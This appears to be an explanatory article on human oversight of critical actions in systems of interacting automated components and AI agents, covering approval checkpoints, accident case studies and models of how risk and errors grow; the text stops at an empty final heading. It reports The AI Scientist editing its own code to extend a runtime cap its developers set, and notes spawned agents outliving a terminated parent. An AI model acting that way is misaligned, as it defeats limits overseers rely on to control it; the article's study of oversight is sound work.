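# Human oversight of critical actions in systems with many interacting automated components

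## Critical actions, interacting components and human review

Human oversight of an automated system means that people can see what the system is doing and can stop or correct it. The most familiar form is approval, where the system prepares an action, such as a payment, a deletion or a new machine setting, and a person must agree before it happens. Approval has become harder because software proposes actions faster than people can read them. Much of that software also now exchanges work with other programs, controllers and AI models, so a series of steps can do harm even though each step looks acceptable on its own.

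A component is any part of such a system that acts by its own rules or judgement, such as a thermostat or a bank's fraud filter. An agent is a component consisting of an AI model that carries out a task in several steps and acts through tools such as a command line or a payment system. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that there is no consensus on the exact definition of an agent, but that most agents have some independence in planning, deciding and acting.

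*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes the mechanism as a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. A chatbot that answers once has no such loop. The surrounding software is the natural place for a checkpoint because it stands between the model's proposal and the action.

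Two components are connected when one can change what the other does or the information it has. They can be connected through messages or shared files. For example, two office assistants that never exchange messages can still affect each other through the same calendar. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found few organisations that deliberately built systems of connected agents. The exceptions included coding tools that start several worker agents for parts of one job, and productivity assistants that may affect each other through shared documents. Connections through shared documents are hard to oversee because nobody designed them and they probably don't appear on any diagram.

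A critical action is one whose harm would be serious and hard or impossible to undo. IMDA gives the examples of deleting a database and making a payment above a set amount. Whether an action is critical depends on the circumstances as much as on the action itself. Deleting a database may take only an afternoon to fix if there is a fresh backup, but may put a company out of business if there isn't. Actions that cross organisational boundaries are also harder to undo. Reid and colleagues point out that once money or data has passed to another organisation, the sender cannot reverse the transfer alone and has to seek redress through slower human and legal processes.

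An emergent unsafe action is a harmful action that arises from how components interact and that nobody could find by examining each component alone.

### When every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguishes two kinds of accident in her safety engineering book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). In a component failure, a part doesn't meet its specification, as when a valve sticks or a sensor stops working. In an unsafe interaction, every part meets its specification but the system as a whole still causes harm.

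*Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* (Leveson, 2019) describes a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device disabled cars being carried on a ferry, and nobody could drive them ashore.

No part failed in that story, and a more reliable device would have stranded the cars more consistently. *Engineering a Safer World* defines reliability as the probability that a part satisfies its requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Engineers can improve reliability without affecting safety. The standard remedies for failure, such as sturdier parts or a spare that takes over, don't prevent unsafe interactions in which no part fails.

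A component can also be unreliable but safe. An operator who ignores the written procedure is unreliable in Leveson's sense, yet operators have prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that were unsafe in the circumstances. One good reason to have a person in the system is that a person can notice when the specification does not fit the situation, which a component that merely follows its specification cannot do. But operators have also caused accidents by departing from procedure, so this reason alone is not enough to decide how much discretion they should have.

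Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that unsafe interactions matter more than they once did, largely because of software. A computer is more likely to do what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous than to wear out or stop at random. Operators also now spend less time controlling physical processes and more time supervising the automation that controls them, and they make mistakes when they are confused about the system's state.

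Agents make the two kinds of accident harder to tell apart. Whether an agent has failed depends on its requirements, which people usually give in ordinary language, with gaps. Reid and colleagues describe an invented case in which a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights near a conference venue. The chatbot passes on an accurate plain-text summary that leaves out the departure airport and the class of seat. The booking agent fills both gaps with the usual values, which suit an executive flying from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

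The fault is easier to find in the handover between the agents than in either agent. The summary was accurate but incomplete, and the defaults are usually right. Reid and colleagues propose a handover form with named fields, so that the booking agent stops and asks when a field is empty. A human reviewer who saw only the purchase would find a valid flight and a plausible traveller. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have to know what the contractor had asked for and where the contractor was.

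The harm in this case is a wasted fare, but the same problem can arise when the stakes are higher. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, states that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In its example, when a new employee joins, a personnel agent must coordinate with one agent that grants computer access and another that sets up payroll. A company could test all three separately and still learn little about what happens when one of them acts on a record that another is about to correct.

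### Where a person can act

A person can set limits before the work starts, approve an action before it runs, watch the work with the power to stop it, or audit the result. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) ask whether the person intervening knows enough about the system, can see what it is doing, has real control over it and has time to use that control. Approval deserves separate treatment because it is the only one of the four interventions that holds the action until the person decides, though Passi and Singh treat it partly as a setting and partly as a form of monitoring.

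Human oversight begins with setting limits. Someone decides which files and services a component can reach, whether it may change them or only read them, and how much money or computing time it may use. This person can decide without hurrying, which is the main advantage of acting at this stage. But they have to foresee a harmful course of action before any component takes it, and in a connected system they also have to foresee what the other components will be doing.

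A component must also be unable to change the limits placed on it. Passi and Singh describe the testing of The AI Scientist, an automated research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. Its developers capped how long an experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the cap, the system tried to extend it by editing the code, although the developers wanted it to shorten the experiments.

Approval requires less foresight because the reviewer has a concrete action to judge. However, the component must wait for the reviewer, and so must everything that depends on it. Organisations can choose how often this happens, and IMDA sets out a scale of options. At one end, a person approves every action. Further along, the agent stops only at significant steps, such as any payment or database write, and further still, only at critical steps or failures. At the other end, it never stops for approval,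 though someone may audit it later. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and recommends checkpoints at high-stakes or irreversible actions.

At a checkpoint, the reviewer needs to know what the action will change, whether anyone can undo it and what led up to it. When many components act at once, the reviewer also needs to know what the others are doing, and a prompt that shows a single proposed action leaves this out. Passi and Singh remark that a confirmation prompt is often easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. That may explain why approval is such a popular safeguard, even though reviewers often miss dangerous actions shown to them.

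Unlike approval, watching lets the work continue. The person has to notice a problem, understand it and stop the system before the harm is complete, so success depends on how much time they have. That depends largely on coupling, meaning how quickly and directly a change in one component affects others. A supervisor may have hours when coupling is loose, but may have less time than it takes to read a warning when it is tight.

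A full log is of little use at that speed, so the watcher needs a few signals that show problems early. Passi and Singh describe a biologist who checked an agent's analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines did not, an earlier step had gone wrong. The check took seconds, but it would miss an indexing error that shifted every label by one video frame, because the plot would still look plausible.

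Reviewers also need a working way to stop the system. Reid and colleagues propose letting reviewers pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access to its tools and roll back actions that are still in preparation. They also warn that when agents can start other agents, terminating the first does not necessarily terminate the ones it started. Those agents can keep running without oversight unless designers make the shutdown signal pass down the chain.

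An audit has no such deadline. It can take as long as the organisation will pay for, and it can reveal problems that no check on the output would. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent computed the average speed of a group of flies to within the permitted error. The scientists discovered only when they reconstructed the procedure that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

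Reconstruction of this kind needs a complete record and someone able to read it. Passi and Singh cite a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five agents, which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer the question. Better records can help reviewers find a decisive step that is hard to locate, but some harms have no such step. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for an outcome that emerged from many individually reasonable actions.

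An audit alone comes too late for a critical action, because the harm is by definition not easy to repair. An audit may prevent the next accident, but preventing the first requires limits, approval or a watcher who can act in time to stop it.

### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions they let through, and their false alarm rate is the share of safe actions they stop. Both rates also apply to an automated check, which is a program or AI model that allows or blocks another component's action. An automated check can also escalate an action, which means passing it to a reviewer. Escalating a safe action counts as a false alarm.

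Suppose that a reviewer sees 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous.

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer lets it run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Safe action | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The miss rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%, and the false alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Because safe actions are so much more common than unsafe ones, about three quarters of the actions the reviewer stops (49 of 64) are safe, even with this low false alarm rate. The share of correct decisions is misleading, because this reviewer decides correctly 94.6% of the time, while someone who approved everything without looking would score 98% despite a miss rate of 100%.

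Nobody can calculate reviewers' miss rate from an ordinary approval log, because a dangerous action they approved looks just like a safe one until the damage appears. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known bad actions among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. This works for dangers that someone has thought to construct.

Such counts do not measure emergent unsafe actions well. The rates depend on classifying each action as either dangerous or safe, but disabling a car that is moving with its engine off is sensible in a street and harmful on a ferry. The counts also cover only the actions that reach a reviewer. If the rule is to escalate any payment above £10,000, and several agents together send forty payments of £9,000 to the same wrong account, none of the payments reaches a reviewer, so the loss is not counted as a reviewer's miss.

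Whether human approval is an adequate safeguard for a system of many components depends on three questions. The first is how risk grows as components and connections multiply, and whether it outpaces any plausible supply of reviewers. The second is how often reviewers catch a dangerous action that reaches them, and how much attention this takes. The third is whether engineers can find unsafe interactions before the system runs, so that the limits they set in advance are based on more than the hazards they can imagine. Leveson's answer to the third is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which explains accidents by starting from interactions and treats broken parts as only one way to lose control.

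## Accidents caused by interactions between components

Investigators have documented four accidents, in spaceflight, aviation, finance and cloud computing, in which components that mostly followed their own rules together caused harm. The people in charge of the spacecraft had no chance to intervene, and those responsible for the two aircraft had less than a minute. Engineers had many hours to respond to the cloud outage, but they could only repair the damage.

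### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

Mars Polar Lander was a NASA spacecraft due to land near the Martian south pole on 3 December 1999. Its signal stopped as planned when it turned to enter the atmosphere, but never returned. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory managed the mission, and its review board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the lander was probably lost because its descent engines shut down too early. The board based this conclusion on the software and on tests with similar hardware. It could not confirm the cause from flight data because the project had saved money by not transmitting any during the descent.

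Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust could tip the lander over. The software was therefore designed to shut them down as soon as any one sensor signalled contact on two consecutive readings, taken 10 milliseconds apart.

The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could make a sensor briefly signal contact. In the tests that JPL describes, these false signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Those of 20 milliseconds or more always covered two readings. When a signal covered two readings, the software recorded a touchdown for that leg and never cleared the record.

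About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software began to act on the sensors. It first rejected as faulty any sensor that was signalling contact at that moment. The legs had stopped shaking by then, so the sensors passed this check. The software then used the touchdown it had recorded earlier and shut down the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at roughly 20 metres per second.

The system requirements prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was close to the ground. Engineers left this rule out of the more detailed document they wrote from those requirements for the programmers. Another requirement was to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor load steady. Whether the software failed depends on the document it is judged by, because it did what the programmers' document required but violated the system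 requirements.

Nobody could have stopped the shutdown during the descent, but people had several chances to find the problem earlier. A test on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signals. Two weeks later the programmers reviewed their code without the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the false signals. In June 1998 technicians tested the legs with the software running, but they had wired the sensors wrongly because of an error in a drawing. They corrected the wiring but didn't repeat the leg deployment.

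Another chance to catch the flaw came in the last weeks before the landing. After NASA lost another Mars spacecraft that September, more than 50 experts drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the landing could go wrong. It included a premature touchdown signal, but the contractor's description of the software and its testing convinced the experts that this would not happen. The flaw took one added line of code to fix, but according to JPL it came to light only when an engineer testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised to see the engines cut out anyway.

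### The Überlingen collision, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Both aircraft also had TCAS, an onboard collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is dangerously close. The two units coordinate by radio, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

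The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders and radio recordings. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
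| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew tells the controller that it is making a TCAS descent |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Boeing pilots followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending.

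The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS. Either set of instructions would probably have worked if it had been the only one. The Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below a Boeing that had stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart vertically.

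As FlightGlobal reported, the BFU found that the design of TCAS required crews to follow its instructions. But it judged the international regulations on conflicts between TCAS and a controller, and the national rules and operating instructions derived from them, incomplete and partly contradictory. In a near miss over Japan in January 2001, one crew had likewise obeyed a controller while the other obeyed TCAS.

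The controller had no display of TCAS instructions, so he could learn of them only from a crew. The Boeing crew reported theirs 13 seconds before the collision. Maintenance on the radar system had also removed the visual conflict warning from his screen. The audible warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it.

Controllers in Karlsruhe, in the neighbouring German airspace, received a warning about two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone Zurich. Maintenance had also taken the main telephone line out of service, and the Karlsruhe controllers could not get through. A second controller was on duty in Zurich that night but had gone to rest. According to the BFU, the company's management had tolerated this arrangement for years when traffic was light.

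The loss of the visual warning mattered more than the audible alarm that nobody heard, because by the time the alarm sounded, the controller had already given his first instruction and TCAS had contradicted it. A visual warning as early as the one in Karlsruhe would have let him separate the aircraft before TCAS became involved.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes. The staffs of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their account almost five months later in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010). Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt when, at 2:32 p.m., a fund manager started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, was meant to protect an existing investment against falling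 prices.

The manager made the sale using a program that, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, fed orders to the market at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Tying sales to volume is usually sensible for a large position, because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers.

This time, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and hold little overnight. These programs limited how many contracts they held, so they soon resold what they bought, often to one another. This raised the volume without bringing in buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the fund manager's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. In 14 seconds shortly before the low point, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their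 combined holdings.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although it does not prove that prices would have kept falling without it. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising. The program had sold only about 35,000 of its contracts by the pause, so the same rule that had helped drive prices down did much less harm once buyers returned.

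The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had systems that stopped automatically after large price movements, so that staff could check the data and decide whether to continue. This was prudent for each firm, but when many of them withdrew at once, some shares had almost no serious buyers or sellers left. A few trades went through at a cent a share and others at $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points before closing down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

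People at each firm could see prices falling and could switch off their own programs, but they couldn't see how other firms' programs were reacting or how much of the volume consisted of the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Before the sale began, the fund manager could more simply have chosen a program that took account of price, or had a person manage the trade. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later concluded that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

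### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing services to other companies, and many of those services depend on its database, DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address directory. The details of the failure come from AWS's own report, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

AWS updates the addresses automatically because there are hundreds of thousands of them and they change constantly. A component called the Planner decides which machines should receive traffic and writes a plan. Three components called Enactors apply the plans. They work independently in separate locations so that two can carry on if one stops.

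On the night of 19 October, one Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in use, but then ran into unusual delays while working through its list. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them and started to delete plans that were long out of date. At that moment the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address in the region and, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted that plan because it was old, although it was now in use.

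This deletion removed every machine's address from the directory entry, so new connections to DynamoDB in the region failed. It also left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so the third Enactor could not help even though it was as healthy as the other two. The rules were all reasonable: check before applying a plan, keep trying after a delay, and clear out old plans.

The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the source within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but by then other automated components were no longer working properly. One of these managed the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. It had lost contact with many servers and now tried to reconnect to all of them. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for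 this. Its engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines.

A program that checked the health of load balancers, which share traffic among servers, caused further problems. New servers came into use before their network settings arrived, so the program repeatedly marked healthy equipment as unhealthy, removed it and put it back. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal. The disruption ended at 2:20 p.m., more than fourteen hours after it began. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault.

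Requiring approval for each change would have done little to prevent this outage. A reviewer asked to approve the deletion of a plan many versions out of date would have had every reason to agree. To refuse, they would have needed to know that a delayed Enactor had just put that plan back into use, and the clean-up program lacked this information.

### Perrow's case that some accidents are unavoidable

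Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have accidents of this kind however well people run them. He developed the argument after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. By "normal" he meant that such accidents follow from the nature of the system, not that they are frequent.

Perrow says a system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see or quickly understand. This is likely when one part serves several purposes, or when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect measurements. He calls a system tightly coupled when its steps must happen in a fixed order, with little time to intervene and little slack to absorb a mistake.

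When a system is both complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, as a nuclear plant is, small faults can combine in ways nobody expected, and the harm can spread before anyone works out what is happening. A university is complex, but people usually have time to sort out surprises. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand well how its parts interact.

Perrow thought that better management could not solve this, because complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of organisation, and no organisation can provide both at once. Complexity requires people close to the problem who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires immediate, rehearsed obedience to central instructions because there is no time for discussion. The Tupolev crew faced a similar dilemma when they had a few seconds to decide whether to obey the controller or the machine.

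Safeguards do not necessarily help, since each one is another component that can interact with the rest. A safeguard may act at the wrong moment, hide a fault that people would otherwise have noticed, or encourage managers to run the system closer to its limits. Perrow's examples include the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where designers added metal plates late in the project as a safety measure. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

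Perrow wanted societies to give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he thought accidents were inevitable and the possible harm too great. For many other technologies, he recommended changes that would make them less complex or less tightly coupled. But his theory is hard to test because it doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. Deciding how complex a system is also takes judgement, and almost any system looks complex once investigators have spent months tracing how it failed.

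### The reply from high-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, a group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, asked why some organisations that did dangerous work had so few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and observed US air traffic control, a power company with a nuclear plant, and Navy aircraft carriers. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick also worked on this question.

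*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's claim about authority, because they changed how they made decisions as conditions changed. In quiet periods, orders came down the ranks. When work became intense, people deferred to whoever had the relevant skill, even if that person was junior, and in an emergency everyone took up a role they had rehearsed. On an aircraft carrier's flight deck, even a low-ranking sailor who saw a danger could halt landings.

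*Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (Weick, 1987) suggests that training and shared experience teach people the same assumptions and priorities. Leaders can then let them decide on the spot, because they will tend to choose what the leaders would have chosen. High-reliability researchers also viewed redundancy more favorably than Perrow did, because several people watching the same aircraft landing can catch one another's mistakes.

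This work is good evidence that organisation matters, but weaker evidence that it is enough to prevent accidents. The researchers chose organisations for their good records and did not compare them with similar organisations that had bad ones. The chosen organisations also trained constantly and had unusually generous resources. A company that runs many automated components with a small staff may not be able to copy them.

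### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining the safety record of US nuclear weapons. The case seemed to favour the high-reliability view, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no weapon had gone off by accident or started a war by mistake. If the record turned out to be worse than it appeared, that would strongly support Perrow's theory.

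Sagan found many close calls. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. Alarms also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and someone from the command post had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

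In another case, a safeguard created a danger of its own. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as they would have expected in an attack.

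Sagan also found that the organisations learned less from these events than high-reliability theory would predict. People had reasons to protect their careers and their units, and secrecy kept information from people who could have used it. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better.

His evidence doesn't settle the matter, because a close call can be read either as a near-disaster caused by unforeseen interactions between parts or as a disaster that people and backups prevented. The Thule case is harder to reconcile with the high-reliability view, because the added protection created the danger.

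### Leveson's criticism of both schools

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that Perrow's normal accident theory and research on high-reliability organizations both confuse safety with reliability. Perrow's theory starts with failures that combine, while high-reliability research looks for ways to make performance more dependable. Neither accounts for an accident in which every component meets its specification.

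Some critics thought Perrow was too pessimistic. Engineers have more tools than redundancy, and they can change the design choices that make a system complex and tightly coupled. They can remove a hazard, simplify a design or build in more time to respond. Perrow was right that redundancy has limits, but that doesn't make accidents inevitable.

Leveson and her colleagues argued that the systems most often cited in high-reliability research are less complex or less tightly coupled than Perrow's. Air traffic control, for instance, keeps aircraft far apart so that controllers have time to correct a mistake. They also questioned the advice to leave decisions to the people on the spot. Several people can each make a sensible local decision and still cause an accident together, because none of them can see what the others are doing. Investigators using Leveson's alternative, STAMP, identify the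 constraints that would have kept the whole system safe and examine why nobody enforced them.

### Which view the four accidents support

The loss of Mars Polar Lander fits Leveson's view best. The descent was tightly coupled and the interaction was subtle, as Perrow would expect, but engineers could have foreseen it. They had measured the false signals, the system requirements included a rule meant to guard against them, and the resulting failure was in the fault tree. High-reliability research helps explain why nobody connected these facts. JPL found that much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week, that many key technical areas had only one person, and that communication between groups had broken down.

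The Überlingen collision also supports Leveson, since two sources of instructions controlled the same aircraft without a consistent rule about which took priority. It gives Perrow some support too, because the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) was an added safeguard that made a new kind of conflict possible. TCAS is still worth keeping, since it works well when both crews follow it. The high-reliability school can point to the lack of redundancy in Zurich, where one controller was resting, a warning was missing and the telephones were out of service. But the Tupolev crew did discuss the contradictory instructions, and more people in a cockpit do not help much when the rules don't make clear which instruction to follow.

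The AWS outage gives some support to both Perrow and the high-reliability school. The three Enactors are a good example of Perrow's point about redundancy, because a single Enactor could not have conflicted with another. The recovery is better evidence for the high-reliability school, because skilled engineers improvised when they had no procedure to follow, but they did so only after the addresses were gone. A rule that no component may delete the plan in use, which is the sort of constraint Leveson has in mind, would have prevented their deletion.

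The flash crash is the strongest case for Perrow's argument. The programs belonged to competing firms, reacted within seconds and affected one another in ways that no firm could observe. High-reliability research has little to offer here, because there was no single organisation whose staff could share a culture or rehearse an emergency. Even so, the five-second pause counts against the idea that an accident in such a system can't be stopped once it starts. The exchange could stop the programs without understanding how they were affecting one another, because it needed only a rule for when to halt trading and the authority to apply it to everyone who traded there.

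## How risk grows with the number of components

The AWS outage involved only a Planner and two Enactors, and the Überlingen collision involved two aircraft and a controller. A system of several hundred components has far more opportunities for such conflicts. The increase depends on whether the harm comes from one faulty component, a combination of components, or an error that passes from one component to the next.

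### Faults in single components

Suppose that every component has the same chance p of a harmful fault on a given day, and that any one fault is enough to cause harm. Suppose also that the faults are independent, so a fault in one component does not change the chance of a fault in another. Each component gets through the day safely with probability 1 − p, and all n of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful fault is therefore:

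1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of n components independently has a probability p of 0.1% of developing a fault on a given day, the risk of at least one fault that day is about 1% for 10 components, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. While the risk is small, it is close to n times p, so doubling the number of components almost doubles it. The risk levels off as n grows only because a probability cannot exceed 100%. The average number of faults continues to rise in proportion to n, from one a day with 1,000 components to ten a day with 10,000.

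This kind of growth is manageable. To keep the daily risk at 1% as a system grows from 10 components to 1,000, engineers would have to make each component about a hundred times less likely to fail. That is demanding, but they can test and improve components one at a time. A company could also hire reviewers in proportion to its components, so each reviewer would have as many faults to look for as before.

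### Harmful pairs and larger combinations

Testing components one at a time does little about emergent unsafe actions, which come from combinations. The simplest combination is a pair. Each of n components can pair with n − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting each pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair has an independent chance q of causing harm on a given day, the chance of at least one harmful pair is:

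1 − (1 − q)^(n(n − 1)/2)

In the table below, p is one in 1,000 and q is one in 100,000.

| Components | Chance of a faulty component | Pairs | Chance of a harmful pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 45 | 0.05% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4,950 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 499,500 | 99.3% |

With these values, harmful pairs become more common than faulty components in systems with more than 201 components. A small pilot could therefore be misleading. A company that ran ten components for a year would expect three or four faults but have only about a 15% chance of seeing even one harmful pair. It might reasonably conclude that component faults were its main problem, then find that harmful pairs outnumbered faults in the full system.

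If reviewers must check every pair of components, hiring them in proportion to the number of components does not keep each reviewer's workload constant. With one reviewer for every ten components, the only reviewer in a system of ten has 45 pairs to check, while each of the hundred reviewers in a system of 1,000 has 4,995.

The number of larger groups grows even faster. A system with ten times as many components has about 100 times as many pairs, 1,000 times as many groups of three and 10,000 times as many groups of four. A system of 1,000 components contains about 166 million groups of three. Even if each group had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm on a given day, the daily risk would be about 15%, compared with 0.02% for a system of 100 components. If groups of any size can cause harm, the number of possible groups roughly doubles with each added component.

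These formulas probably overstate the daily risk because pairs are not independent. A badly designed component may cause trouble in many of its 999 pairs at once. This leaves the average number of harmful pairs unchanged but concentrates them on fewer days. A more serious problem is that the formulas treat every pair of components as able to interact, which is true of few real systems.

### Errors that spread

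An error can also start in one component and pass to others that rely on its output. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this for groups of AI agents, using mathematics similar to that of epidemics. The model follows a single false claim, such as the wrong version number for a piece of software, while the agents read one another's messages in rounds. It uses four quantities:

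- β is the chance that an agent that has accepted the claim gets a particular reader to accept it in one round.
- δ is the chance that an agent that has accepted the claim drops it in one round, for example after checking another source.
- A is a table of connections, with a 1 where one agent reads another's messages and a 0 where it does not.
- ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, meaning the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It measures how much the connections alone multiply a small error per round, once the error has settled into a steady pattern of growth.

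Let s_i be the probability that agent i currently accepts the claim. Its value in the next round is:

(1 − δ)s_i + (1 − s_i)[1 − ∏(1 − βs_j)]

The product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The term before the plus sign is the chance that the agent already accepted the claim and keeps it, and the rest is the chance that it newly accepts the claim from at least one of its sources. While few agents accept the claim, the expression in square brackets is close to the sum of the βs_j. Each round then multiplies the error by about 1 − δ + βρ(A). The error grows if this factor is greater than 1, which happens when:

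βρ(A) > δ

An invented example shows the effect of topology. If β is 0.05 and δ is 0.4, the error grows only when ρ(A) is greater than 8. When every component reads every other, ρ(A) is n − 1, so the error grows in any system of more than 9 components. When components exchange messages only with a central hub, an error takes two rounds to go from the hub to the n − 1 others and back. ρ(A) is therefore the square root of n − 1, and the error grows only in systems of more than 65 components.

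With 20 components, a small error grows by 55% per round if every component is connected to every other, but shrinks by 18% per round if they connect only through a hub. In the fully connected system, the error becomes ten times as large in a little over five rounds. A person watching the system would have about five hours to notice this growth if each round takes an hour, but about five seconds if each takes a second. The tight coupling that worried Perrow therefore matters as much as the number of connections. The hub is also a risk, because an error that takes hold there can reach every other component in the next round.

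Xie and colleagues tested the model on groups of five agents over five rounds, with 20 trials for each of four topologies. They planted a random codeword, counted how many agents repeated it, and fitted β and δ to the results. The model's curves were typically off by about 3 percentage points for a hub or a one-way chain, 4 points when all agents were connected, and 7 points for a chain with some connections running backwards. On logs from simulated attacks, where the false claim was part of a realistic task, the typical error was about 17 points.

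The close match in the codeword tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers adjusted two values to fit only four points on each curve. The experiments also could not test whether errors start to grow at the predicted system size, because the fitted δ never exceeded 0.10 and, in groups without added protection, β was large enough to put even two agents reading each other over the threshold.

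The threshold also misses spread in the one-way chain. The chain has no loops, so its spectral radius is zero and it never meets the condition for growth. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents, because each one usually passed it to the next. An error can do harm without circulating if it reaches the end of a pipeline, where a component may act on it. Xie and colleagues fairly describe their threshold as a heuristic for early analysis.

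### May's limit on large random systems

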